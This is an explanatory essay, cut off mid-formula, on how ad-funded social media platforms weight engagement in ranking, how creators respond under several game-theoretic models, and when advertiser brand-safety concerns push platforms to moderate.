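# Engagement, content quality and brand safety: the trade-offs in platform ranking policy

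## How an ad-funded feed earns money and chooses posts

Social media platforms such as Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X show each user a feed, which is a list of posts or videos that software orders for them. Ranking policy is the set of choices a company makes about that order. Most large platforms charge users little or nothing and earn most of their money from advertising. Their ranking choices affect how much attention they can sell to advertisers, which posts reach a large audience, and what appears next to an ad.

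Debates about ranking policy concern three aims: engagement, content quality and brand safety. Engagement is whatever users do that a platform can count, such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and time spent. Quality has several meanings. Brand safety, which advertisers want, means keeping ads away from content that no advertiser should fund. A good cooking video can serve all three aims. A filmed quarrel between two online celebrities may draw more comments, even though many viewers would say they did not want to see it and some advertisers would refuse to appear beside it. Posts like the quarrel cause most of the difficulty in ranking policy.

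### How software orders the posts

A platform company wants revenue and users who come back, but it cannot measure either goal post by post, so its software needs another way to decide which of several hundred posts to show one person at one moment. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains that companies use engagement as a proxy. Every post gives immediate feedback, because the user either engages with it or scrolls on, and a user who engages is more likely to return and see more ads.

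X released the code for its main feed in January 2026 (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026) and updated it in May (X, 2026). The software first gathers candidates: recent posts from accounts the user follows, and posts from strangers that a model matches to the user's past interests. It drops duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts the user has blocked. For each remaining post, a machine-learning model estimates the probability that the user will take each of fifteen actions, including liking, replying, reposting, following the author, muting, blocking and reporting. The software multiplies each probability by a number called the action's ranking weight and adds up the results to score the post. It then lowers the scores of additional posts by the same author, picks the highest scorers and runs a last check for spam, violence and gore.

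Other feeds have the same skeleton. LinkedIn's model, which *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) describes, predicts whether a member will stay on a post past a set length of time and whether the member will like, comment on or share it; weights then combine the predictions. On Instagram, according to the Meta engineers Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline and Incremental*, the late stage of ranking scores a few hundred candidates per request, again with a weighted sum:

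score = (weight₁ × predicted action₁) + (weight₂ × predicted action₂) + …

The prediction for an action can be a probability, such as a 0.05 chance of a comment, or an expected amount, such as minutes watched. Each prediction is for one viewer and one post. The weights multiply these predictions, and the blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* corrects the common misreading that they multiply the likes a post has already collected.

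A small example, with invented posts and numbers, shows how much the ranking depends on the weights. One candidate is a tutorial and the other is a clip of two people feuding. The model predicts more likes and viewing time for the tutorial, and more comments for the clip.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Expected minutes watched | Score with weights 1, 15 and 0.1 | Score with weights 1, 1 and 0.3 |
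|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutorial | 0.06 | 0.01 | 3 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Feud clip | 0.04 | 0.05 | 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.54 |

With weights of 1 per like, 15 per comment and 0.1 per minute, the tutorial scores 0.06 + 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.51 and the feud scores 0.04 + 0.75 + 0.15 = 0.94, so the feud ranks first. Changing only the weights, to 1, 1 and 0.3, puts the tutorial first, with 0.06 + 0.01 + 0.90 = 0.97 against 0.04 + 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.54 for the feud. If the like and minute weights stay at 1 and 0.1, the two posts tie at a comment weight of 4.25, and any higher comment weight puts the feud first. Real platforms have used quite different mixtures. When Narayanan wrote in 2023, Facebook's ranking centred on a blend of likes, reactions, reshares and comments, and YouTube's on expected watch time.

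The same weights can also produce different orders for different people. Suppose another user comments a quarter as often, so that the chances of a comment fall to 0.0025 for the tutorial and 0.0125 for the feud. Under the comment-heavy weights, the scores become 0.40 and 0.38, and the tutorial ranks just above the feud. Chen and colleagues found a similar dependence on the viewer at Instagram, where the predicted chance that a viewer will like a post had a rank correlation of 0.69 with that viewer's past rate of liking, so much of the prediction reflects the viewer's habit rather than the post. A heavy weight on comments should therefore most affect the feeds of people who already comment a lot.

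The formula doesn't account for the tone of a comment. X's list of actions has a single entry for replies, which covers both a thank-you and an insult. The formula corrects for this by giving negative weights to some actions, such as blocking, muting and reporting on X. If the feud clip in the example also had a 0.005 chance of being reported, and a report had a weight of −100, its score would drop from 0.94 to 0.44, below the tutorial's. But few people report a post that merely leaves them feeling worse, so negative weights capture strong objections much better than mild regret.

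Companies tend to set these weights by experiment and seldom by debating what a comment should be worth. Chen and colleagues write that Instagram tunes its weights through live experiments, judging the results by a few headline metrics. A statistical method uses the results so far to pick the next setting to try. Meta's apps measure visits and retention mainly by sessions and daily active users. Engineers can add a term to the formula within hours and remove it as quickly, so the main risk of a change is its effect on the headline metrics.

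### Three flows of money

In the first flow, advertisers pay the platform for views, usually at a price per thousand, so ad revenue equals the number of ads shown multiplied by the average price. Meta (2026), the owner of Facebook and Instagram, reported revenue of $64.60 billion for the third quarter of 2026, and MediaPost's *Meta Q3* (2026) puts advertising revenue at $63.06 billion, or about 98% of the total. EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026) reports that the number of ads shown rose 10% that quarter and the average price rose 14%, which together account for nearly all of the 26% growth in ad revenue.

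Ranking most directly affects the number of ads a user sees, because a user who stays longer sees more of them. According to another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, companies tune feeds to session length, engagement and return visits because these metrics represent the attention they can sell. Ranking can also affect the price of ads, if advertisers pay less to appear among quarrels. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a user sees 40 ads a day at $5 per thousand, which earns the platform 20 cents. If a feed with more feuds keeps that user long enough to see 48 ads, the platform earns more unless the average price falls below about $4.17, a drop of one sixth. The size of the drop depends on how many advertisers notice the change and mind it.

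The second flow passes part of the ad money on to creators, the people and firms who post to win an audience and usually earn money from it. YouTube has more than 3 million creators in its partner programme (YouTube, 2026). On ordinary videos, it pays them 55% of the net revenue from ads on their own videos. On Shorts, its feed of brief vertical videos, ads run between videos, so YouTube adds up the month's ad revenue, uses some of it to help cover music licences, divides the creators' pool by share of views, and pays each creator 45% of their allocation. A Shorts creator's ad income therefore depends on views, regardless of which ads ran before or after their videos. Fans also pay some creators through memberships and tips, and YouTube passes on 70% of that money.

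In the third flow, a sponsor pays a creator directly to promote it. The creator typically gets a fee plus a percentage of the resulting sales, according to the sociologist Angèle Christin, who interviewed more than a hundred creators and describes these deals in Stanford Engineering's *The future of influencers*. US advertisers' spending on creators rose from $13.9 billion in 2021 to $29.5 billion in 2024, according to the *2025 Creator Economy Ad Spend & Strategy Report* (2025) from the IAB, the online advertising industry's trade body. The IAB forecast $43.9 billion for 2026, as Digiday reported in *Here's what the creator economy is expected to look like in 2026* (2025). Only $11.6 billion of that pays creators to make and post content. A larger sum, $13.2 billion, pays to spread the sponsored content further on social media, so a sponsor often pays the creator first and then the platform.

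At $5 per thousand views, an advertiser pays half a cent for each view of its ad, but it risks its reputation if the ad runs beside objectionable content. Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining brand safety* that the advertiser also funds whoever produced the content, often without seeing the page, because automated auctions place the ads. The platform is harmed only if many advertisers react together. This happened in 2017, when The Times of London found big brands' ads running beside extremist videos on YouTube and, by the newspaper's count, more than 250 advertisers suspended their spending.

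Where the platform shares revenue, the creator is the most exposed to financial loss. YouTube doesn't guarantee creators any payment, and a platform can respond to complaints with demonetisation, which cuts or ends a creator's share of ad revenue on a video or channel that stays online. On Shorts, creators who did nothing wrong can also lose income, because an advertiser that leaves takes its money out of the shared pool. A sponsor is in a harder position than an ordinary advertiser because it chose the creator, its name is in the video, and it cannot blame an automated auction. The platform is usually not a party to the sponsorship contract and loses little. No one in any of the three flows pays for harm to the people who appear in a video or watch it.

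Advertisers also disagree about which content is unsuitable for their ads. Brand safety is a minimum standard for every advertiser, while brand suitability is each advertiser's own tolerance for lawful but sensitive content that meets that standard. *Explaining brand suitability* (Rijo, 2026) gives the example of a toy maker and a video game publisher that reach opposite conclusions about the same page. The industry has drawn up shared categories and risk tiers for these decisions, but each advertiser still sets its own limits.

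### What counts as harmful drama

Harmful drama is lawful content that attracts attention through feuds, humiliation, provocation or hostility and leaves participants, viewers or third parties worse off. The definition requires both drama and harm. A comedian's roast of a willing friend may hurt nobody despite the insults, and a dull video with bad medical advice can do real damage without being dramatic.

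Feuds between creators, real or staged, are the most familiar variety. Christin told Stanford Engineering that creators who live on sponsorship, platform payments or support from fans tend to develop different styles and often clash, and that these conflicts are what people mean by drama on social media. Viewers can rarely tell whether a feud is staged, and those who join in may harass a real person either way.

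Rage bait is content that a creator makes to provoke. Christin connects it to what the psychologist Jeanne Tsai calls high-arousal negative content, meaning posts that shock people or make them angry or afraid. Rage bait mainly harms viewers and any group it targets.

In a humiliation stream, a participant endures insults or rough treatment live on camera for an audience. Raphael Graven, a 46-year-old Frenchman known online as Jean Pormanove, died after two other streamers subjected him to violence and humiliation for several days on his own live video stream. Reuters' *French men get suspended jail sentences over livestreamed death* (2026) reports that both men received suspended jail terms in August 2026. It also reports that the court in Nice found them guilty of inflicting violence and, for the insults, of incitement to hatred, although a lawyer for one of them said Graven had apparently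 consented.

The Graven streams fall outside the definition because that verdict found them criminal. For illegal content, the policy question is how well platforms and courts enforce the law. With lawful drama, a platform can choose to promote the content, leave it alone, show it to fewer people or stop paying for it. The Graven case also shows that a live format built on ridicule can become criminal during a broadcast, and that a participant's apparent consent does not settle whether it has.

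A policy against harmful drama needs to distinguish it from legitimate controversy. War reporting upsets people, an exposé of a fraud leaves the fraudster worse off, and political opponents are often hostile to one another. A useful rule of thumb is to ask whether the conflict would exist without the audience. A dispute over a tax law would, and so would the fraud, but much of a creator feud would not. The rule fails in borderline cases, such as a politician who picks fights mainly for the views, so any policy will involve some contestable decisions. Software that detects only anger or conflict would flag the reporting along with the feuds.

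### What quality can mean

Quality has at least three meanings in this debate. The most common is stated preference, meaning what users say they want when asked, which can differ a good deal from what they click on. In the experiment on Twitter (now X) in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, users did not prefer the political tweets that the engagement-based ranking chose for them, so stated preference is a better guide to what users value. Ranking by stated preference reduced angry, partisan and hostile content, though it may also have reinforced echo chambers by showing people more of what they already agreed with.

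*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) let participants choose which values their feed should express. The study used a language model to label how strongly each post expressed those values, then reordered the feed to match. The new order had no correlation with the engagement order, so a post's engagement rank indicates almost nothing about how strongly it expresses these values. This does not mean that engagement ranking works against them.

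Quality can also mean how highly experts rate the content. Before turning to creators, Christin studied online newsrooms around 2010, when journalists first received detailed traffic figures. The journalists had been trained to seek the respect of peers and editors, which they earned by covering politics, international news and culture, but readers clicked on sex, scandal, celebrities and cat memes. A reporter could spend a month on a story that nobody clicked on and not know whether it was good. Expert judgement is informed, but it also reflects the tastes of a profession, and few users would want a feed that only editors had approved.

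Accuracy is the narrowest of the three meanings and the easiest to check, but it doesn't help in judging much of what appears in a feed. A dance video makes no claims, and a clip in which one creator humiliates another can consist entirely of true statements.

Engagement, quality and brand safety overlap only in part because different people judge them at different times. Users decide within seconds whether to engage with a post. Quality depends on what users think later, or on what an expert or fact-checker finds, and measuring it usually means asking someone. Advertisers consider how a post might affect their own reputation, which has little to do with whether the post is any good. A cat meme suits nearly every advertiser, even if its quality is low. During the Covid-19 pandemic, by contrast, advertisers blocked "critical and educational topics" about the disease, according to Amit Shetty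 of the standards body IAB Tech Lab, whom Rijo quotes. High-quality posts can also get little engagement, since a post that answers a question in ten seconds may satisfy its reader completely and leave the platform almost nothing to count.

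## How creators respond to what the ranking rewards

A ranking formula affects which posts creators make next, as well as which existing posts people see. If feud clips outrank tutorials for long enough, some tutorial makers will start feuds and others will give up. The live experiments that companies use to tune their formulas mostly miss this response. Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022) give two reasons in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*: a platform cannot easily sort creators into test groups without cutting each of them off from part of the audience, and creators often adapt only after a delay.

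A platform can think through creators' responses in advance by modelling ranking as a leader-follower game, or Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the others respond after seeing that move. The platform leads by setting its ranking weights, and creators follow by deciding what to make. To solve the game, the platform works out what creators would make under each possible set of weights, then compares how well each outcome serves its goals. If it leaves out creators' responses, it judges new weights only by how well they rank posts made under the old ones.

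### A small model of collaboration and feuds

Khadka (2025), in *Game Theory in Social Media*, reduces the creator's decision to two options, "collaboration" and "beefing", which means feuding in public. The platform puts weights on clicks, watch time and shares, and sponsors punish drama:

creator's payoff = (click weight × clicks) + (watch weight × watch time) + (share weight × shares) − (sponsor penalty × drama risk)

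Khadka invented the numbers in the model, so it is an illustration rather than evidence. Khadka had gathered data on 6,000 YouTube videos but discarded it because the searches favoured large channels. In the main example, a collaboration earns 2 units of clicks, 5 of watch time and 3 of shares, with no drama risk. A feud earns 5 units of clicks, 2 of watch time and 4 of shares, with a drama risk of 3.

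| Weights on clicks, watch time and shares | Sponsor penalty | Collaboration | Feud | Creator's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 1.5 | 1 | 2 + 10 + 4.5 = 16.5 | 5 + 4 + 6 − 3 = 12.0 | Collaboration |
| 2.5, 0.5 and 2 | 1 | 5 + 2.5 + 6 = 13.5 | 12.5 + 1 + 8 − 3 = 18.5 | Feud |

When watch time has the largest weight, the collaboration scores higher than the feud, 16.5 to 15, even if sponsors impose no penalty. When clicks and shares dominate, the feud scores 21.5 before the penalty, 8 more than the collaboration. Each unit of penalty removes 3 points, so the penalty must exceed about 2.67 for the collaboration to score higher. Sponsors would have to be nearly three times as strict to offset the platform's weights, although in practice part of the penalty comes from the platform's own demonetisation rules.

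The first result depends heavily on the assumption that feuds hold viewers for less time. If a feud earned the same 5 units of watch time as a collaboration, it would outscore the collaboration by 18 to 16.5 even under the watch-time weights. The model therefore does not establish that rewarding watch time discourages drama, which depends on how long people actually watch feuds.

Khadka also lets the payoffs change over time. As a creator repeats a strategy, viewers tire of it and its watch time shrinks, while the sponsor penalty for feuding grows. A feuding creator should return to collaboration when the two payoffs meet. With the click-and-share weights and a starting penalty of 1, the feud pays 18.5 − (3 × penalty growth + viewer fatigue) × t after t periods, and collaboration pays 13.5 − 2.5 × viewer fatigue × t. The switching time is therefore:

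t = 5 / (3 × penalty growth − 1.5 × viewer fatigue)

With penalty growth of 0.5 and fatigue of 0.1 per period, the creator switches after 3.7 periods. The formula fails for longer feuds. With both rates at 0.1, it gives a switch after 33 periods, but watch time reaches zero after 10 periods and cannot fall further. From then on, the creator's payoff is 17.5 − 0.3t from the feud and 11 from collaboration, so the creator actually switches after 21.7 periods.

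The formula also wrongly assumes that viewers have grown tired of collaborations that the creator has not been making. Khadka defines t as the number of consecutive periods in which a creator has repeated the same strategy, so viewers should not yet be tired of a feuding creator's first collaboration. With that correction, the two feuds last 3.1 and 13.3 periods. The correction also reverses Khadka's conclusion that viewer fatigue can prolong feuds, because fatigue now applies only to the feud.

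Khadka's model cannot predict which weights a platform would choose. The platform in it maximises the same weighted sum of clicks, watch time and shares, without the penalty. Doubling every weight doubles that sum even if users behave as before, so the platform's payoff has no upper limit and no set of weights is best. Doubling the weights also reduces the effect of a fixed sponsor penalty. In the click-and-share case, the penalty needed to stop the feud would rise from 2.67 to 5.33. A usable model would measure the platform's success by something the platform cannot set for itself, such as ad revenue, and would let viewers leave, which Khadka's model does not.

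### Quality and clickbait

*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) gives viewers that choice. Each creator decides how much to invest in quality and how much to rely on gaming tricks, which raise engagement but make the post worse for the user. Examples include a misleading headline or an insult that provokes angry replies. Harmful drama fits this description in its effect on viewers, but the model leaves out harm to the people in the video.

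In the simplest version, the three quantities are:

- user's benefit = quality − (tricks / tolerance) + baseline
- engagement = quality + tricks
- creator's cost = quality + (trick cost × tricks), with a trick cost of at least 0 and below 1

Tolerance is how willing the user is to put up with tricks, and the baseline is what the user would get from a post that took no effort. Two or more creators each make one post without knowing what the others will make. When a user arrives, the platform considers only the posts that would leave that user no worse off than closing the app, and picks the one with the highest engagement score. The winning creator receives 1, and all creators pay for their own posts, whether or not they win.

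Immorlica and her co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no creator can do better by changing strategy alone. Their central theorem is that, when all users have the same tolerance and tricks take some effort, a post with more tricks has at least as much quality in equilibrium as a post with fewer. Tricks raise engagement with less effort than quality does, so a creator uses as many as users will tolerate, and then has to add quality before adding more tricks. If tolerance and baseline are both 1, a creator can use 1 unit of tricks with no quality, but 1.5 units require 0.5 of quality to keep the user from leaving. A platform should therefore expect some of its most manipulative posts to be well made, and software that searches for shoddy work would miss them.

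The table compares ranking rules by the theory's equilibrium averages for two creators, with tolerance and baseline both equal to 1.

| Ranking rule | Trick cost | Quality of the post the user sees | Engagement | User's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement | 0 | 0.67 | 2.33 | 0 |
| By engagement | 0.1 | 0.52 | 2.03 | 0.003 |
| By engagement | 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.19 | 0.08 |
| By quality | Any | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
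| At random | Any | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Random ranking is far better for these users than ranking by engagement. When the platform chooses at random, creators gain nothing from effort, so they make posts with no tricks, each worth the baseline of 1. When it ranks by engagement, creators compete by adding tricks until the user is almost ready to leave. Immorlica and colleagues prove that engagement ranking is always worse than random ranking for users with identical tolerance and a positive baseline. If the baseline is zero or negative, users get no benefit under either rule. When users differ in tolerance, either rule can be better for them, and Immorlica and colleagues construct an example with two types of user in which engagement ranking is better.

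In the table, quality also falls as the cost of tricks rises. A creator will never spend more than 1 on a post, because that is the value of winning. If tricks are free, all of it can go to quality. At a trick cost of 0.5, a creator can produce at most 0.33 of quality alongside 1.33 of tricks. Immorlica and her co-authors infer that publishing the ranking formula, which makes it easier to game, could raise the quality of what people see. This is a weak argument for publication, because additional tricks offset the gain in quality and the user ends up no better off. In the table, the user's benefit is lowest when tricks are free.

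Engagement ranking produces the most engagement in this example, but that result also depends on users being alike. If there are many types of user whose tolerance for tricks differs widely, a creator cannot tailor one post to all of them and so aims at one type. With N types, the creator can expect to win only about 1/N of the audience, and so invests less. Average quality is then at most 1/N, compared with two thirds under quality ranking, where every creator competes for everyone. With enough types, total engagement can also be lower than under quality ranking. Although engagement ranking gets the most engagement from any fixed set of posts, it can lead creators to make posts that get less engagement overall.

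Ranking by quality is an idealised alternative because platforms often cannot observe quality directly. The model also assumes that users can judge a post before spending time on it, and that the platform never recommends a post that would leave a user worse off. Real feeds offer less protection, and if users sometimes stay for posts they regret, creators can add tricks without adding the quality that the model requires.

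Immorlica and her co-authors tested this with a survey of 1,730 Twitter users who had rated tweets from their own feeds. They used likes as a proxy for quality, and the user's rating of the author's anger, from 0 to 4, as a proxy for tricks. Angrier tweets had more likes, with a correlation of 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. These correlations are weak, and non-political tweets in the chronological feed showed essentially none. Likes are also a form of engagement, so the test cannot distinguish angry tweets that are well made from angry tweets that people simply enjoy.

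*CHASE* (2026) offers some support for the broader concern. In its simulation, a large language model ranks documents on six subjects, and simulated creators repeatedly rewrite their documents to climb the ranking. Over 20 rounds, the features the ranking favoured became less aligned with independent judgements of quality, even though the ranking model never changed. The size and pattern of the effect varied a good deal between subjects. The setting resembles an AI search engine more than a social media feed, and the simulated creators have no reputation to protect.

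### Exposure games: what creators choose to make posts about

The clickbait model concerns how well creators make a post, while Hron and his co-authors study which audience they aim it at. In what they call an exposure game, a recommender that the platform has already trained describes every user and every post as a list of numbers. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results to score how well the post suits the user. Creators choose where to place their posts, and each wants the largest possible share of a fixed pool of attention. All posts have the same overall strength, so a post that appeals more to one group must appeal less to another. The chance that a user sees a given post is:

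chance = exp(post's score / temperature) / sum of exp(score / temperature) over all posts

The temperature controls how closely the feed follows the scores. At zero, each user sees only the highest-scoring post. At a high temperature, weaker matches appear almost as often as strong ones. Platforms deliberately show some weaker matches, a practice known as exploration, because the software learns what people like by showing them unfamiliar posts.

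Hron and colleagues prove that when the temperature, which controls how much the ranking explores, is high enough, there is an approximate equilibrium in which every creator makes the same post, aimed at the average user rather than a niche. No creator can gain more than a small amount by making something else, and that amount shrinks as the temperature rises.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose 60% of users care only about cooking, 40% care only about gaming, and there are five creators. At zero temperature, three creators can make pure cooking videos and two can make pure gaming videos, and each reaches 20% of the audience. Nobody wants to change, because a blend of the two subjects would lose both groups to the specialists. If the temperature is 1 and all five creators make the same blend, which scores 0.83 with cooking fans and 0.55 with gaming fans, each still gets 20%.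 A creator who switched to pure cooking would score 1 with cooking fans and 0 with gaming fans, and would fall to 18.7% of the audience. At this temperature, the higher cooking score attracts too few extra cooking fans to make up for the gaming fans lost.

Hron and his co-authors show that when each creator must choose one kind of post, there may be no stable outcome, or equilibrium, and creators could keep changing what they post indefinitely. If creators can spread their work over several kinds of post, an equilibrium always exists.

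Their most practical proposal is to run this kind of model before changing an algorithm, to audit what the change would encourage creators to make. They tried it on film ratings from 943 users and music data from 13,698 users, with either 10 or 100 simulated creators. At the highest temperature they tested, the simulated creators converged on nearly identical posts in both datasets. In the film data, where 71% of users were men, more detailed descriptions of users and posts led the simulated creators to make content that favoured men more strongly. A live test of user satisfaction would miss both effects, at least until creators had adapted.

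Exposure games don't model quality or harm, and they assume that all creators have the same skill. But they suggest how a hostile tone could spread beyond the people who like it. If the recommender predicts that most users will react to insults, the post aimed at the average user will contain some. The games also assume that creators know exactly what the algorithm favours, whereas real creators have to guess, and their guesses matter as much as the actual weights. The survey in *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026) asks creators whether they believe that inappropriate comments affect how likely algorithms are to promote their content, and for how long. A creator who believes that such comments help has a reason to leave them up, even if the belief is wrong.

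### Attention as a reward for effort

In these models, attention is a prize that creators compete for. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) treats it more like a wage, which the platform gives creators to get better posts. Reach is valuable to creators even when the platform pays no money for it. The paper cites a forecast by the research firm EMARKETER that sponsored content will provide 59% of US social media creators' revenue in 2026, against 24.4% from platform payouts.

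In their model, a post's quality equals the creator's ability multiplied by effort. Creators value attention and dislike effort. Viewers enjoy quality only in their favourite category, and watching anything, including an ad, is itself a burden. The platform earns money from each ad viewed and has to leave viewers no worse off than if they had stayed away, so better posts let it show more ads. But it also has to give creators some of its viewers' attention to motivate them to make those posts.

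The main result is an "attention cliff", in which creators below a certain ability receive no attention and those just above it receive a substantial amount. A simplified case with invented numbers, in which the platform knows each creator's ability, shows why. Of 1,000 viewers, 100 like cooking, and a post is worth their time only if its quality is at least 1. Quality is the creator's ability times their effort, and effort equals the square root of the number of people who watch. If a cooking creator with an ability of 0.2 reaches 25 fans, effort is 5 and quality is 1, so the post is just worth watching. If the same creator reaches all 100 fans, effort rises to 10 and quality to 2, so the original 25 are better off too. Because a larger audience improves the post for everyone who watches it, showing it to only some of the fans never makes sense. Creators with an ability below 0.1 get no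 viewers, since even all 100 fans could not motivate a post worth watching, and those just above 0.1 get all 100.

The platform shows the most able creators' videos even to people with no interest in the subject. If the cooking creator's ability is 0.3, the most profitable audience is 225 people, including 125 with no interest in cooking. The extra attention raises the creator's effort from 10 to 15 and quality from 3 to 4.5. The 100 fans gain a total of 150 and the other 125 people lose a total of 125. The platform can turn the difference into ads, provided the 125 get enough from the rest of their feeds to stay. Chen, Li and Preuss call such recommendations attention subsidies. These subsidies are one possible explanation of why people see popular videos on subjects they don't care about, and poor prediction is another.

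Chen, Li and Preuss compare the ad-funded platform with a planner who shows no ads and maximises what viewers gain. If both know every creator's ability and every viewer's tastes, they choose the same posts, including the attention subsidies, and the platform collects the viewers' gain by showing ads. An irrelevant post is therefore not by itself a sign that a platform is neglecting its users. The feeds differ when abilities and tastes are private, because the platform then cannot convert everything viewers gain into ad revenue and has less reason to invest in creators. Under some further conditions, it excludes more low-ability creators than the planner would and gives the rest no more exposure, and often less. Subjects with small audiences are affected most and may disappear from the platform.

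The last part of the model lets the platform reward creators with cash as well as exposure. If creators value extra exposure less as they get more of it, the platform uses exposure alone up to a certain ability and reserves cash for the top creators. As ad prices rise, giving away attention costs the platform more ad revenue, so it shifts from subsidised exposure to cash. The model therefore implies that a law that made ads less profitable, for example by restricting targeting, could put more irrelevant posts in feeds.

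These conclusions all depend on the platform being able to observe quality and reward it directly. In the clickbait model, engagement ranking rewards tricks as well as quality. This difference is the main reason the two models give different answers on whether rewarding creators with attention helps viewers. The loop between attention and effort should strengthen whatever earns attention, so if comments earn it, able creators will put more effort into getting comments.

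### What creators did after real ranking changes

Field evidence is thinner than the theory, and most of it concerns format or subject matter. The clearest case is Instagram's shift towards video in 2022. *The impact of recommender system changes on production and consumption of news* (Bauer and Soulié, 2025) examines 23,283 posts by 20 French newspapers and magazines. After Instagram announced the change in May 2022, likes and comments on video posts rose by 45% relative to picture posts. The outlets made their videos shorter, but increased the share of their posts that contained video by an average of only 5%. The largest increase came after late July, when Instagram had already promised to reconsider the change following protests from users, so a company that measured the effect on creators in the first few weeks would have found little. The study does not examine whether the news became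 angrier.

Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, studied 193 million posts published between 2012 and 2023 from about 17,000 pages and groups that a panel of American users followed. They used earlier trends to estimate what each page and group would have posted without three changes to Facebook's ranking. The largest effect followed the "Meaningful Social Interactions" update of January 2018, which favoured posts that prompt conversation between people and reduced the reach of public pages. In the first year, the political share of posts was 15.5% higher than the earlier trends implied, and by the fourth year it was 22.1% higher. The share rose because there were fewer posts about other subjects, while the number of political posts barely changed.

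Zaman and colleagues describe this as the ranking filtering non-political posts out of people's feeds, but their data cover what pages and groups published, whether or not anyone saw it. A more natural reading is that non-political pages lost reach and posted less, while political pages kept posting. If so, a ranking change altered the mix of content mainly by discouraging some creators from posting, without persuading anyone to take up politics. The estimate is uncertain because Facebook introduced its changes gradually and often alongside others, and elections and the pandemic fell in the same years. When Facebook set out to reduce political content in 2021, the number of political posts fell by only about half a percent and their share did not change measurably.

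The evidence on tone is mostly anecdotal. Hron and his co-authors cite press reports that a Facebook update increased negative political messaging in Poland, and that Jonah Peretti, then chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained in 2018 that the update was boosting junk and divisive content. Those reports are consistent with the theory, but complaints from publishers don't measure what creators posted before and after the change.

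The evidence is better on what creators stand to gain from hostility. *The Politics Attention Makes* (2026) compares posts' engagement with their scores on Perspective, a classifier that rates the toxicity of text from 0 to 1. On X, predicted engagement rises with toxicity up to a score of about 0.14 and then declines. On Bluesky, a smaller rival, it peaks at about 0.31. The top 1% of posts by engagement on X have a median score of 0.039, compared with 0.065 for all posts in the study. These are correlations, and a post's subject could explain part of them. If the pattern reflects what audiences reward, a creator who follows the incentives will become somewhat more antagonistic but stop well short of abuse, at a level that a filter for severe toxicity would not catch.

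## When advertisers make a platform moderate, and when they do not

A platform that sells ads gains from antagonistic posts if they hold attention and loses if they put advertisers off. If risky content (lawful posts that some advertisers would not want near their brands) lets a platform show 10% more ads, its ad revenue rises unless the average price per ad falls by more than about 9.1% (1.10 × 0.909 ≈ 1).

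This break-even calculation uses the average price of every ad on the platform. If only the extra ads sold at a discount, the platform would gain at any price above zero. A scandal that made advertisers wary of the whole platform would cost it far more. The calculation also assumes the extra 10%, although risky content may drive some users away. Estimating the net effect requires a model in which both users and advertisers decide whether to take part.

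### A platform between users and advertisers

Madio and Quinn (2024), in *Content moderation and advertising in social media platforms*, model a single ad-funded platform that hosts a fixed amount of safe content and a fixed amount of risky content. The platform chooses how much of the risky content to remove and what to charge for an ad, and users join free. In slightly simplified notation, the payoffs are:

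- user's gain from joining = u + f × t − g × a
- advertiser's gain from buying an ad = r × n − L × t − p
- platform's profit = p × a − cost of moderation

Users get value u from safe content. The amount of risky content the platform leaves up is t, from 0 (it removes all of it) to 1 (it removes none), and f is users' taste for that content, negative if they dislike it. Each ad is a nuisance of size g to users, and a is the share of potential advertisers who buy ads. Each user is worth r to an advertiser, and n is the share of potential users who join. L is an advertiser's reputational loss from risky content, and p is the price of an ad.

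Removing risky content always attracts advertisers through the brand-safety effect, because it reduces their reputational loss. It also changes the size of the audience, which is the eyeball effect. If users dislike the content, removing it enlarges the audience and attracts still more advertisers, but if they enjoy it, some leave and the ads become less valuable. A platform therefore has a reason to leave everything up only when users enjoy the risky content and advertisers don't mind it much.

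A simple case shows where the line falls. Everyone has an outside option, which is whatever they would do instead, such as watching television or advertising on it. Suppose that the value of these options is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for users and advertisers alike. The share who take part then equals the gain from taking part, so n = u + f × t − g × a and a = r × n − L × t − p. Putting the first equation into the second gives:

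a = (N − p) / (1 + r × g), where N = r × u + t × (r × f − L)

N is what an advertiser would pay to be the only one on the platform. Ad revenue, p × a, is highest when the price is half of N, where it equals N² / (4 × (1 + r × g)). Moderation lowers t, so it raises revenue only if L, the advertiser's loss from risky content, is greater than r × f, the value to the advertiser of the users whom that content attracts.

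The table uses r = 1, u = 0.6, f = 0.2 and g = 0.5, so users enjoy the risky content. It leaves out the cost of moderation.

| Reputational loss (L) | Risky content | Ad price | Advertisers who buy | Users who join | Ad revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | All left up | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.082 |
| 0.4 | All left up | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.027 |
| Any | All removed | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.060 |

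With a loss of 0.1, the platform earns 0.082 if it leaves the content up and 0.060 if it removes it. With a loss of 0.4, removing the content more than doubles revenue, even though the audience falls from 0.73 to 0.50, because the remaining users are worth more to advertisers.

Madio and Quinn also find that L must exceed r × f when users' outside options are evenly spread. Their general version multiplies r × f by the density of users on the verge of joining or leaving, so a platform whose users have nowhere else to go risks less by moderating. The example's numbers fall just outside the ranges Madio and Quinn assume, which require r to be below 1 and u to exceed f + g, but every share stays between 0 and 1 and the algebra still holds.

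### Why angrier advertisers can mean less moderation

Without a moderation cost, the platform in the simple case would remove everything or nothing. Madio and Quinn assume that the cost rises ever faster with the share removed, because the obvious cases come first and the doubtful ones need more work. If the cost is half of c times the square of the share removed, the best share to remove is:

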